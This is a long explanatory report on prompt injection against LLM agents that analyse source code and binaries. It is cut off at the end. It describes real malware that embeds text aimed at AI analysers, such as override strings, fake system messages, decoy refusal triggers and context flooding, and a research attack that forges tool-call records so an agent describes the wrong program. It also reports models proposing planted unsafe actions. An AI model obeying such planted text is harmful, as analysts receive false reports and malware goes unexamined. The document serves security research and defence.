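# Prompt injection against language-model agents that analyse programs

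## How language models analyse programs and where adversarial text enters

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on a large language model. The attacker puts text into material the model will process in order to change what the model does. One form targets models that analyse programs. Companies and security researchers now give language models source code, or compiled software whose source code they do not have, and ask what the software does and whether it is safe. Whoever wrote the software also wrote part of the text the model reads, and can use that text to try to make the model describe the software incorrectly, without changing how the software behaves.

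A *program analysis agent* is a language model that uses tools to work out what a program does and report it. *Adversarial text* is text that someone places in a program or its documents to make the analysing model reach a false conclusion. How much of this text reaches the model depends on the form in which it is given the program.

### Source code, binaries and bytecode

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C or Java. They choose names for the program's parts and add comments, which are remarks for human readers that have no effect when the program runs. A compiler translates source code into machine code, the numeric instructions of a particular processor. The resulting file is called a binary, and vendors often ship only this file.

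Compiling a program often removes some or all of the variable names, function names, comments and data type information that help people read its code, as Shimane, Yoda and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation*. Vendors commonly also "strip" the binary, which deletes the table of internal function names. The text that a program prints or compares while running generally stays, because the program needs it.

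Bytecode is also compiled, but its instructions are for a virtual machine (a program that runs other programs) rather than a physical processor. Android apps, WebAssembly modules in web browsers and smart contracts on blockchains all use it. A single program can mix forms. For example, an Android app may contain both Java and C code, which require different decompilers.

A decompiler turns a compiled program back into readable, approximate source code. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe the usual sequence in *SoK*. The tool first converts machine code into named instructions, then translates these into an intermediate form that does not depend on the processor. It traces how data and control move through that form, guesses at types, and writes C-like code. Many different source texts can compile to the same binary, so the output is only a reconstruction of the original.

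In an example from *Behavioral Containment* (Yang, Luo and Li, 2026), a function named `xmlFreeEntity` in the source comes back from a stripped binary as `FUN_0013a1f0`, and its argument as `param_1`. Named fields become numeric offsets. But some of the functions it calls, which the library makes available to other programs, keep their original names. Decompiled code therefore mixes labels that the decompiler invented with labels that the program's author chose, sometimes on the same line.

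Some newer systems use a language model to make the decompiler's output more readable or to replace the decompiler. Kohli and colleagues warn that such models can produce code that looks flawless but behaves differently from the binary. An analysis can therefore go wrong without an attacker, which matters when measuring an attack's effect.

### Static and dynamic analysis

Static analysis examines a program without running it, so it can miss code that the program downloads or decrypts only at run time. Dynamic analysis runs the program, usually inside a virtual machine that isolates it from the analyst's computer, and observes its behaviour, for instance with a debugger that halts the program at chosen points. It shows only what the program did during that run.

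Radey, West and Fawaz (2026), in *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems*, examined how existing agents divide this work. The agents that analyse statically work on decompiled code. They found no agent that relied on dynamic analysis alone. An agent that runs a program can still encounter text written by the program's author. A trustworthy tool may correctly record that the program sent a message, but the program's author decided what the message said.

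### One program through an agent

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a program, often called a harness, that finds tool requests in the model's output, runs the tools and adds the results to the text the model processes next. That text sits in the context window, which *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (2026) describes as a fixed-size buffer holding everything available to the model when it generates output: configuration files, saved notes and the conversation so far.

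The model often gets access to the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a program to offer functions to a language model. Each tool has a name and a description of its inputs. According to the MCP documentation, the protocol is designed to let the model choose which tool to use.

*Driving Ghidra Static Analysis with Local LLMs (LM Studio + GhidraMCP Setup)*, by a developer writing as sumeshi_kun, gives a small, harmless example. The developer compiled a C program that prints "Hello World." and opened the binary in Ghidra, a free analysis suite with a built-in decompiler. An add-on called GhidraMCP connected Ghidra to gpt-oss-20b, a language model running on the developer's own machine. The developer then asked the model how the binary looked. The model's context window filled roughly as follows.

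| Step | What enters the context window | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| The session opens | Descriptions of the available tools, and any standing instructions | The makers of the agent and the connector |
| The analyst asks | One short question about the binary | The analyst |
| The model calls `list_strings` | Text stored in the file, including the greeting | The program's author, with some text from the compiler and libraries |
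| The model calls `list_functions` | Function names, such as `FUN_00401000` | Ghidra where it had to invent a name; otherwise the author or a library |
| The model answers | Its own report | The model, working from everything above |

The report was correct. It gave the address where execution starts, named the function that prints the greeting, and concluded that this was a simple sample program with no malicious behaviour. But the published log contains only those two tool calls, and neither decompiles anything. The model seems to have inferred what the function does from a list of strings and a list of functions. That inference was safe for a program this small, but it is a conclusion about behaviour based largely on text the program's author supplied.

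A more careful agent would then request decompiled code. Crawford, Phillips and McClure (2026), in *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, used such a pipeline, with Ghidra, GhidraMCP and the coding harness Cline. They point out that the whole conversation goes back to the model with every new query. A string from the first step is therefore still present when the model writes its report, unless the harness has compressed or dropped older text to save space. Even for very small programs, they needed a context window of about 20,000 tokens (a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol).

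Larger programs do not fit in a model's context window. Radey and colleagues cite a malware study in which each of five models used 100 million to 500 million tokens on 104 binaries. The usual remedy is to split the code into pieces and process them in turn, but this loses connections between the pieces. An agent may then read a claim about the program in one piece while the code that would refute it is in another.

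Agents can also write to the project they are analysing. In *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026), the agent renamed functions and saved its changes in Ghidra's database for later use. A connector by the developer 13bm, also called *GhidraMCP*, offers 70 tools. Many only read, but others rename functions, attach comments or alter the program's bytes. If a misled agent saves a wrong name, a later tool call can return it looking like any other fact about the program.

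### What the program's author controls

The *carrier* is the part of a program that holds the adversarial text. In source code, the author can put this text in the comments, names and strings, and usually in the documentation. An agent reviewing a proposed edit to an existing project may also read the change description, which explains what the edit does and why. Compiling removes the comments, and the agent sees documents outside the binary only if someone supplies them. The binary still contains the strings that the program uses, any surviving names, and labels in the file's structure.

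In Santos-Grueiro (2026), *When Binaries Talk Back*, the attacker controls the binary, and so influences what the tools extract from it, but does not control the analyst's instructions, the tools or the policy under which the agent runs. This describes most of the research on the subject fairly well. Nothing has to malfunction for such an attack to work. For example, Ghidra is working correctly when it copies out, word for word, a false statement that the attacker stored in the binary.

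Santos-Grueiro therefore distinguishes which tool made a record from who controls its contents. Both are part of the record's *provenance*, or where it came from. A third question is what the record can prove. Finding a string that names a capability, such as stealing passwords, proves only that the string is in the file, not whether the program steals passwords. Adversarial text can mislead the model by looking like a finding, even if it contains no instructions.

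### Instructions and data in one sequence

Why should text inside a program affect the model in any way other than as an object of study? The answer lies in how a language model receives its input. Crawford and colleagues write the basic computation as

P(rₘ₊₁ | q₁ … qₙ, r₁ … rₘ)

Here q₁ to qₙ are the tokens of the query, r₁ to rₘ are the tokens of the response so far, and the expression is the probability of each possible next token given all of them. The model's software draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the response and repeats the computation. For an agent, the query contains the analyst's question, the tool descriptions and the strings from the binary, one after another. The formula does not distinguish text that the model should obey from text that it should only examine. Developers can put markers around the different parts, but the markers are tokens in the same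 sequence, and their effect depends on the model's training.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK National Cyber Security Centre, compares the two attacks. SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into, say, a website's search box, and the website inserts it into a query without safeguards, so the database executes what should have been a search term. The two attacks look alike because in both, data ends up acting as an instruction.

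David C stresses that SQL injection has a remedy that prompt injection lacks. A parameterised query sends the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database engine never interprets the input as a command. Inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to favour instructions over data, or marking which text is data, can lower the risk, but in his view these methods try to impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix and that designers should limit what a model can do when an injection succeeds.

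He presents this as a forecast, and it does not imply that every attack works or that training makes no difference. The argument still matters a great deal for program analysis, because an agent cannot protect itself by ignoring the untrusted material it was asked to analyse. Comments and names are often true and useful, so an agent that ignored them all would be worse at analysing programs without adversarial text.

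### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In a direct injection, the user is the attacker and writes the misleading text into the request. In an *indirect prompt injection*, the user's request is innocent, but the data the model processes contains adversarial text. This happens, for example, when an analyst asks an agent what a binary does and the agent extracts a string that an attacker planted in the file.

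*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that the model reads. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would have to talk to the model directly, but developers were starting to connect chatbots to search engines and email. Greshake and colleagues placed instructions in hidden comments on a web page and showed that they could steer the answers of Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, when it read the page from the browser's sidebar. They also targeted GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, by putting text into a comment in a software package. This worked in small examples but was very sensitive to the surrounding code, and the effect dropped considerably in larger applications. The models tested are now several generations old, but the paper's description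 of how an attacker's text reaches a model has lasted.

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce output it was trained to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. Misleading an analysis may also involve strange text, but the resulting output, such as a statement that a function is safe, is an ordinary answer that happens to be false. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) point out that someone attacking a system that looks for security flaws does not need harmful output, only for the system to overlook a flaw. A model could therefore do very well on tests of harmful output and still be easy to mislead about code.

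The categories can still overlap in practice. Greshake and colleagues used an indirectly delivered jailbreak to make Bing Chat summarise search results wrongly. They also found that text that the chat window would have filtered out got through when it came from a web page.

### False reports, abandoned analyses and unsafe actions

Adversarial text can do three kinds of harm to a program analysis agent, and each corresponds to a threat that Greshake and colleagues listed for chatbots in general.

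The most dramatic outcome is an unsafe tool action, in which the agent follows text from the program and runs a command or changes a file against the analyst's interests. The potential harm depends on the agent's tools. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) noted that some analysts had already let their agents run shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. In Santos-Grueiro's test of two models on 20 programs, with no outside controls, the models proposed a planted unsafe action in 35 of 40 cases with adversarial text and in none of the 40 matching clean cases. Something outside the model can still stop a proposed action, and the Model Context Protocol documentation recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call.

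In an abandoned analysis, the agent stops early, skips part of the program or returns nothing useful. This wastes the analyst's time and may leave a dangerous program unexamined, although the analyst will usually notice if there is no report.

A false report gives no such signal. The agent finishes, uses its tools in permitted ways and delivers a fluent but wrong account of the program. Crawford and colleagues produced this outcome with a program that prints a greeting. Whoever wrote a malware sample that Check Point Research examined was evidently hoping for the same result, but the attempt failed. Permission checks do not help much, since the agent has permission to write reports. The protocol documentation also advises checking tool results before passing them to the model, but a format check will accept a false statement if it is correctly formatted. The person who receives the report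 is often using an agent because reading the binary by hand would take too long. The false report is therefore the central problem in program analysis, and the other two harms matter mostly where they accompany it or where a defence against them also affects false reports.

### Counting successful attacks

False reports are simplest to measure in a *vulnerability detector*, a system that checks whether code contains a security flaw. A *false negative* occurs when the detector labels flawed code as safe. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the model gives the false answer the attacker wanted. This rate depends on which attempts are included in the denominator.

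In an invented example, a detector checks 100 functions, each containing a real flaw. It flags 60 and misses 40. Someone then adds adversarial text to every function and leaves the flaws in place. The detector now flags only 15 of those 60 and still misses the other 40. The text has overturned 45 of the 60 correct answers, so the attack success rate is 75 per cent.

Other ways of calculating the rate give quite different figures from the same results. After the attack, 85 of the 100 flawed functions pass as safe, but an 85 per cent success rate would include 40 errors that the detector made without the attack. Dividing the 45 overturned answers by all 100 functions understates the rate, because it counts the 40 earlier misses as failed attacks when there was no correct answer to overturn. This favours very poor detectors most. If a detector caught only 10 of 100 flaws and missed all 10 under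 attack, the calculation would give an attack success rate of 10 per cent, although the attack had worked every time it could. For this reason, Sun and colleagues calculate the rate only over flaws that the detector found in the clean code.

The figure of 45 in 100 is also the drop in recall, the share of all real flaws that the detector catches. Recall here falls from 60 to 15 per cent. Someone deciding whether to rely on the detector may care more about this drop.

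Low success rates for individual attacks can also be misleading. Suppose that one text overturns 30 of the 60 correct answers and a second overturns the other 30. Each has a success rate of 50 per cent, but an attacker who can choose between them can overturn all 60. Sun and colleagues therefore also report what they call complete resistance, the share of detected flaws that the detector still catches under every attack they tried, which is zero in this example.

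Reports in free prose are harder to score than a verdict of safe or unsafe, because a model may quote the adversarial text, doubt it, or repeat part of it. Santos-Grueiro does not count quoting or rejecting the text as a failure by the model. Where the output leaves the model's position unclear, he records it as unresolved rather than safe. Sun and colleagues, who require a stricter answer format, count refusals and unreadable answers as successful resistance. Both choices are defensible, but the same unclear answers would make a model look more robust under the second rule than the first.

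## Adversarial text found in real malware

Since 2025, security companies have found adversarial text in malware written to steal data or take over computers. Most of their reports describe the text and infer its purpose without testing it on a model.

### Skynet and FRUITSHELL

In early June 2025 an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a program to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus products and lets researchers search the results. The program's author had apparently named it Skynet. Check Point Research found that it contained a prompt for a language model to forget its earlier instructions, take up an unrelated task and reply that it had detected no malware. The program looked half finished. It checked for signs of a virtual machine and collected a few sensitive files, including a private login key, but printed them instead of sending them anywhere.

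Check Point Research had OpenAI's o3 and then GPT-4.1 examine the code. Both models continued the analysis, and neither gave the answer specified in the string. The test covered only one sample and two models that OpenAI has since replaced, but most later reports include less testing than this.

Skynet was the first publicly reported case, but an earlier one existed. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, traces the practice to FRUITSHELL, a short script from January 2025 that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A two-line comment at the top tells AI systems that they need not analyse the file and falsely describes the script as harmless arithmetic. The comment is mainly a false claim about the program, whereas Skynet's string is an attempt to replace the model's task.

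Over the following 15 months, Fetterman, writing for Cisco's threat research group Talos, found the same comment word for word in nine more scripts by at least four actors. None of the scripts was a version of FRUITSHELL, so people had copied the comment on its own. The copying is good evidence that the idea spread, but it does little to show that the comment works, because pasting in two lines takes almost no effort and the people who did so may never have tested them.

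### Comments in Cloudflare Workers scripts

Cloudflare lets customers run small programs, called Workers, on its network, and checks them for abuse with automated systems that increasingly rely on language models. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes what its threat intelligence team found in March 2026 while following a surge in scripts that relayed VPN and proxy traffic. One script contained thousands of lines of repetitive comments in several languages, under headings addressed to AI, intended to persuade an automated auditor that the code was safe.

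The comments did not stop the team from noticing the script, and the team reported their sheer number as the anomaly. Cloudflare does not say whether the comments had misled a model before then. Its researchers later ran a large experiment, but they inserted the comments themselves into 100 scripts already known to be malicious or abusive, so the results concern the technique in general and not the script from March. The results varied with the model and with how much of the file the comments took up.

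### Shai-Hulud and Hades

Shai-Hulud is a worm that spreads through packages, bundles of reusable code that developers download from public registries such as npm (JavaScript) and PyPI (Python). It steals passwords and access keys from developers' machines and uses them to publish infected versions of more packages. On 12 May 2026 its source code appeared on GitHub, apparently released by TeamPCP, the group behind it.

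Accounts of the leak often mention a string meant to stop Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from analysing the malware. The original report, OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source*, places the string outside the leak itself, in the GitHub account of someone who had copied the leaked code and proposed an addition to it. OX Security suspected that this person belonged to TeamPCP, partly because both liked cats, but said it could not be sure. Dataminr (2026) also places such strings in attacker-controlled repositories, but attributes them to TeamPCP without expressing doubt.

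Analyses of the worm support this reading. Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026), based on a copy obtained before GitHub removed the original, lists four capabilities that earlier reports had missed, and a refusal string is not among them. The worm does target Claude Code, but it does so by changing a project's settings so that the malware runs when a developer starts a session. This is ordinary code execution and does not depend on misleading a model. None of these reports tested whether the refusal string stops Claude Code. The case shows that someone handling the malware wanted to keep an AI system from looking at their account, which is less than the usual retelling suggests.

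The location of the text is clear in Hades, a wave of infected PyPI packages that came to light on 8 June 2026. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* reports that the main JavaScript file opens with a long comment containing fake system instructions and material likely to trigger a model's safety rules. The computer skips the comment and runs the data-stealing code below it. But if a scanner gives a model the beginning of the file, the model may refuse before it reaches any of that code. The attacker apparently wanted to cause this refusal, unlike someone writing a jailbreak, who wants to overcome one.

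StepSecurity (2026) describes the text differently, as an order to ignore the code, classify the package as verified and clean, and write a favourable report. The comment may contain both kinds of text, or the companies may have examined different versions, since Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) lists two variants of the file.

A model's refusal to analyse a package may go unnoticed, because package scanners process files in bulk and often nobody is waiting for each result. Zscaler points out that a system that treats "no finding" as "clean" will let the package through after a refusal, just as it would after a false report.

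None of the three companies reports testing the comment on a model. Socket's post shows the company's AI scanner correctly describing a malicious package from the same campaign, but that package did not include the JavaScript file containing the comment. The result therefore does not show whether the scanner can withstand the comment, which a reader asked about when Schneier (2026) quoted Socket's account in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*. Socket also stresses that conventional methods, such as matching known code patterns or monitoring behaviour, still work on Hades.

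### macOS.Gaslight

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes the most elaborate published example, a working espionage tool for Macs. Someone uploaded it to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026, and an update to Apple's built-in malware scanner drew attention to it in early June. The tool receives commands through the messaging service Telegram. It gives its operator a command line on the victim's computer and can copy browser data, command histories and the file where macOS stores passwords.

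The binary also contains a 3.5-kilobyte block of 38 invented system messages. Some are about expired access tokens, processes stopped for lack of memory, full disks and operations that fail repeatedly. Others are warnings about injection vulnerabilities or supposed static-analysis findings. The messages are about the analysis session, and SentinelLABS concludes that they are meant to make an agent abort its work, cut it short or refuse to continue. As far as the report describes them, they don't include any claim that the program is harmless.

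This text differs from a list of false statements in its format, which imitates the markers that a harness may put around untrusted material. The model may mistake one of these imitations for a real marker and treat the lines after it as messages from the system it is running on, rather than as more untrusted material.

The messages are also shrewdly chosen, because agents do run out of memory, their access tokens do expire, and stopping is often the right response. An agent that believed the messages would be acting sensibly on false information. Skynet's string is an instruction to change tasks in the middle of the job, which no analyst would want, so it is easier to recognise as hostile.

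A shortened analysis could do more harm than a missing one. The script that collects the passwords is stored in the binary in encoded form, so an agent has to decode it before reading it. If the agent listed the strings, met a series of apparent failures and summarised what it had so far, the analyst might receive a report that looked complete but omitted the password theft.

The same binary contains plenty of evidence that it is malicious. The names of its 15 configuration settings are stored as plain text, and several refer to a Telegram chat room, upload addresses and ways of staying installed. The binary also includes the operator's command menu. An agent that continued the analysis would have a good chance of working out the program's purpose, which may be why the adversarial text is written to end the analysis instead of disputing its result.

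It is unknown whether any of this works. SentinelLABS examined the program statically and reports no trial of the text on any model or agent. It also does not name an analysis tool whose format the markers match. A mismatch would presumably make the text less effective, since a model that has seen one style of marker throughout a session is less likely to accept another, but this is also untested. The static scanning engines on VirusTotal still did not detect the file when the report appeared, but this does not show that the text misled them, because many such engines look for known patterns and do not use a language model.

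SentinelLABS assesses with high confidence that Gaslight belongs to a group of macOS malware aligned with North Korea, because Apple's detection rules place it in a family that the company already associates with that country. Skynet could have been one person's experiment, but Gaslight suggests that a well-resourced group thought language models were common enough in malware analysis to justify writing 3.5 kilobytes of carefully formatted text. However, the report describes an uploaded file and mentions no known victim.

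### Cases reported since July 2026

UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used a malicious script in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script contains a decoy request for help with building a nuclear weapon. A model that refuses the request may stop before it reaches the code, which downloads and installs further malware. Markovic (2026) covered the case on 31 August in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, and ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) gave a fuller account on 10 September.

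ESET named the technique GuardBreaker and describes it as an attempt, but does not say whether the target used a language model to scan files or how such a model responded to the script. ESET infers from the comment that the group thought the target's defences might include an AI system. This fits the group's recent attacks, in which it also checked for well-known analysis tools running on the victim's machine. But the comment takes so little effort to add that it could equally be a precaution taken without any knowledge of the target.

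ESET also describes an npm package that repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times before its malicious code. The apparent purpose was to fill the model's context window, so that the malicious code would fall outside what the model could practically examine. The phrase itself makes no claim about the program and gives no instructions.

In October, Fetterman counted 84 samples in four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The families are FRUITSHELL and three that Talos calls PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. Because Talos assigns its own names, these families may overlap with cases other companies have reported, so adding up the companies' figures could count the same malware twice.

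### Evidence of success

Talos also provides the main figure for how well this kind of text works. In its tests, the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35 per cent of runs. This is a share of test runs, not of samples or real attacks, and Talos may have counted results that favoured the attacker without matching the exact false answer the text asked for. Still, the rate is far from the complete failure that Check Point Research saw with Skynet, and it could be useful to an attacker who only has to add a few lines of text. But Fetterman notes that the text must be readable to reach the model, which means defenders can search for it.

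No report described here documents an attack that got past a real organisation's defences because adversarial text misled a model. Secondary accounts sometimes imply otherwise. For example, the Tom's Hardware article on Hades is headlined *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, but it says only that the text might stop a cursory check.

The OECD's public database of AI incidents has an AI-generated entry on Gaslight, *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis*. According to the entry, the messages cause agents to misinterpret or abandon their analysis and so enable data theft. On that basis, it classes the case as an incident, meaning that harm occurred, rather than a hazard. SentinelLABS had reported only what the text was designed to do. A count of successful attacks based on such a database could therefore include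 attacks that were never shown to have worked.

The lack of a confirmed success is weak evidence that no attack has succeeded. Researchers learn of these samples because a person or a conventional tool noticed them. If adversarial text caused a scanner to approve a package and nobody looked again, the attack would go unreported.

### How common the technique is

The same selection makes prevalence hard to judge. Talos searches specifically for text addressed to AI systems, so its 84 samples show that the technique exists in some variety, but not what share of all malware uses it. Package counts can overstate how often attackers choose the technique. Socket had linked 60 malicious PyPI files to the wider campaign by the time of its report, but some lacked the file with the comment and others carried copies of the same payload, so they are closer to one decision by one author than to 60 independent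 attempts.

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about collections of samples in general. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gathered 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 of them (3 per cent) on its customers' computers. Most of the rest were demonstrations, researchers' uploads, files that companies had submitted to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with an AI product's name on it.

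That figure does not apply directly to adversarial text. The 405 samples include programs that a language model helped to write and programs that only borrow a chatbot's name, and the report does not separate out those that try to mislead an analysing model. The records from customers' computers cover only one company's customers. They end in June 2025, the month Check Point Research described Skynet, so they predate the Cloudflare scripts, Hades, Gaslight and GuardBreaker.

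## Forged tool output inside compiled programs

Security companies have tested very little of the adversarial text they found in malware. Crawford and colleagues, three researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School, wrote small, harmless programs containing such text and had an agent analyse them. Unlike Gaslight's messages, which try to end the analysis, their text imitates part of the agent's own earlier work, in which the agent supposedly noticed a decompiler error, repeated the step and received the code of a different program.

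### The forged record

Compilation removes comments, so Crawford and colleagues put the injection in stored strings. Compilers usually discard data that a program never uses, so the program has to use the string in some way, however trivial. Ghidra then shows the string's contents in the decompiled code of the function that refers to it.

Each attack involves a real program, which runs, and a *target program*, which the attacker wants the agent to describe instead. In the main example, the real program only prints "Hello, World!", while the target program prints the first ten Fibonacci numbers.

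The string in the hello-world program opens with a remark, written as if by the agent, that the decompiler's result was faulty and that the agent will repeat the step. The string then gives a record of a tool call and its result. The result is genuine Ghidra output, but it comes from the researchers' earlier analysis of the Fibonacci program. A closing remark presents the analysis as complete and anything further as unreliable. The researchers found wording for the two remarks with a genetic search, which repeatedly recombines and alters the most successful candidates.

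An agent's tool use is recorded as ordinary text, so an attacker who knows the format can forge a record of a call that never happened.

The hello-world binary prints its greeting and exits when run. When an analyst asks the agent what the binary does, the model calls the decompiler on its main function. Ghidra decompiles the function and copies out the string correctly, and GhidraMCP passes the result to the model. The model mistakes the forged record in the string for part of its own session, ignores the real code, and reports that the program prints Fibonacci numbers.

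The attack leaves the real code visible. The instruction that prints the greeting is in the same tool result as the forged record, and the model could have based its report on that instruction.

### Why a model may accept the record

The idea came from an earlier demonstration with a number-guessing game, in which a chatbot accepted an invented transcript as an accurate record of the conversation. *ChatInject* (2025) had also placed forged conversation turns in an agent's tool results, but its aim was to make the agent carry out a malicious instruction, whereas the hello-world attack only has to make the agent describe the wrong code.

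An agent's software normally labels text with a role, such as user, model or tool output. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer the role of a text largely from how it sounds, even when the label contradicts it. In the internal values of four models, text that sounded like a user but was labelled as tool output still registered as user text with an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent, depending on the model. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where this confusion was weakest to 70 per cent where it was strongest.

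This is a plausible explanation for the hello-world result, although Ye and colleagues did not study program analysis. It best fits the two remarks, which arrive as tool output but sound like the model. The false code between them really is decompiler output, so a model could recognise it as such and still be wrong about which program it came from, because a role label does not identify the program.

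Training a model to rank its sources leaves the same gap. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a ranking for conflicting instructions in which tool output comes last, just below the model's own messages. A forged remark that the model mistakes for its own would rank one place higher than other tool output. But the ranking is meant for choosing which instruction to follow, and it doesn't help the model choose between two conflicting decompiler results, since both are tool output.

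### Results on four programs

Crawford and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, in their pipeline of Ghidra, GhidraMCP and Cline. They chose it largely because the search needed a model that could run on a single graphics processor, the analysis needed a large context window, and few models met both conditions.

| What the program does | What the agent reported | Functions in the program |
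|---|---|---|
| Prints "Hello, World!" | Prints the first ten Fibonacci numbers | One |
| Checks whether a certain file exists and, if not, creates it and writes text to it | Adds two numbers entered by the user | One |
| Adds two fixed numbers and prints whether the sum is greater than 10 | Compares two temperatures and prints whether the weather is warm or cold | Two |
| Computes a factorial | Averages the numbers in an array | Two |

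The agent described the target program in all four cases. Ordinary error is very unlikely to explain most of these results. A weak model might well misread a simple program, but it would hardly come up with the Fibonacci sequence by chance when the real code only prints a greeting.

The file-checking program comes closest to what a malware author would want, because it changes something on the computer while the report describes harmless arithmetic. Other evidence should have contradicted the report in this case, since creating a file normally requires calls to library functions that adding two numbers does not need.

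For the two-function programs, the researchers placed a forged record in each function and reused wording that had worked on the simpler programs. They also gave the real program and its target the same number of functions, with the same names. Otherwise the agent might have looked for a function that did not exist, or found one that the false account did not cover.

This requirement makes the third result harder to interpret. The function that adds two numbers has a name that refers to temperature, which by itself supports the false report. Crawford and colleagues do not describe a run with the misleading name but no forged record, which would have separated the two effects. The same problem may affect the factorial program. The two single-function programs are therefore better evidence that the forged record itself misled the model.

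The researchers also considered placing one forged record in the main function to persuade the agent that it didn't need to look at the other functions. They expected this to be less reliable, since an agent might examine them anyway. A person might also become suspicious if the report described a large file as a very simple program.

### The same files against a larger model

Without running a new search, the researchers then gave the same four binaries to GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with about 117 billion parameters. This tested *transfer*, the success of an attack found on one model when used unchanged against another. GPT-OSS-120B also described the target program in all four cases.

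The model called an additional tool and found the text that the programs print, which gave it more evidence than the attack had supplied. For the hello-world file, it listed "Hello, World!" among the printed strings but still concluded that the program prints Fibonacci numbers, even though a program that does only that would not need the greeting.

In one of the two-function files, the model did try to explain the code that did not fit, suggesting that the programmer had reused older code. Real programs often contain leftover code, so the guess was reasonable, but here the model was treating evidence against the false account as a harmless detail. Giving an agent more tools will not help much if it interprets each new finding in light of a conclusion it has already accepted.

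The hello-world report gave no direct sign of an attack, because the model's list of strings did not include the forged record. An attentive reader might still have wondered about the greeting.

That report is also hard to score. During the search on Qwen3-8B, the researchers required the answer to mention the target program's behaviour and omit the real program's. An answer that lists the greeting might fail this test, although its conclusion is just as false. A study that applied this stricter test to GPT-OSS-120B could have recorded the model as resisting the attack.

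Four successes out of four probably overstate how well the attack transfers. In *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering*, Crawford and McClure (2026) later made 20 programs of this kind. All 20 misled Qwen3-8B, but only 13 (65 per cent) misled GPT-OSS-120B. The results are compatible, because with a true success rate of 65 per cent, four independent attempts would all succeed about 18 per cent of the time. The perfect score against Qwen3-8B is also a biased estimate, because the search had tuned the text to that model.

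### Limits of the demonstration

Crawford and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept. It shows that the attack can work, but they do not report repeated runs or a success rate for any of the four programs. A model's output is partly random, so a second run on the same binary could produce a different report.

All four programs are typical of an introductory programming course, and none is malicious. Real malware may contain hundreds of functions, network addresses, library calls and other evidence that an attacker would have to explain in a false account. The researchers leave open whether the method would work on such programs.

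In this pipeline, Ghidra's decompiler cuts off any string longer than 2,048 characters. The forged record has to contain the target program's decompiled code as well as the two remarks, so the target function must be very short. If the record is cut off, the attack fails and the model may detect the remaining fragment. This limit comes from one tool's settings and does not indicate that models resist longer text.

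The choice of models also limits the findings. Both were openly available models from 2025, and the researchers left commercial frontier models for future work. GPT-OSS-120B may have been a relatively easy target even then. In an OpenAI test in which a user's message tried to override the system's instructions, it scored 78 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini. That test did not involve tool output, so it is only indirect evidence.

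The two models that Santos-Grueiro tested for unsafe actions, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, are newer. Both had often proposed the unsafe action in earlier sessions. In 32 later sessions with records from real analysis tools, neither did, although the planted string reached them every time. The programs and the way the text was presented had both changed, so it is hard to say which change made the difference. A model that refuses an unsafe action can still write an inaccurate report. In another part of the same study, both models repeated a false claim about the program in all 32 drafts where several tool records seemed to support it.

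Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that a human analyst who looked at the decompiled code would readily find the forged record suspicious, because it is a long, unnecessary string. They intend the attack for automated systems, which it might evade or make too unreliable to use.

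## False claims in comments and change descriptions

A lot of adversarial text is simpler than the forged tool output in the hello-world program and just makes false claims about the code. The comment that spread from FRUITSHELL, for example, describes a remote-control script as harmless arithmetic. A comment above a flawed function might say that a security team has already audited it. These claims aren't instructions, so they could still mislead a model that refused every instruction it found in a program.

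Since many comments are true and useful, the difficulty is in deciding which ones to believe.

### Claims the model can check

Thornton (2026) wrote several kinds of false comments for *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*. In one kind, the comment describes a database query as parameterised, and so safe from SQL injection, when the code just below it pastes the user's input into the command. A model can detect that the comment is false by reading the code.

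The other kind of claim is that a filter elsewhere in the company's systems has already checked the input. An agent cannot confirm or refute this from the file alone, however well it reads code, but it can still report that the function is unsafe by itself and that someone needs to verify the filter.

Many claims in comments and change descriptions can be verified only if the analyst gives the model enough of the project's code. If a comment says that another file performs the missing check, an agent with access to the whole project can open that file, but a model that receives only one function cannot.

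### Thornton's test of false comments

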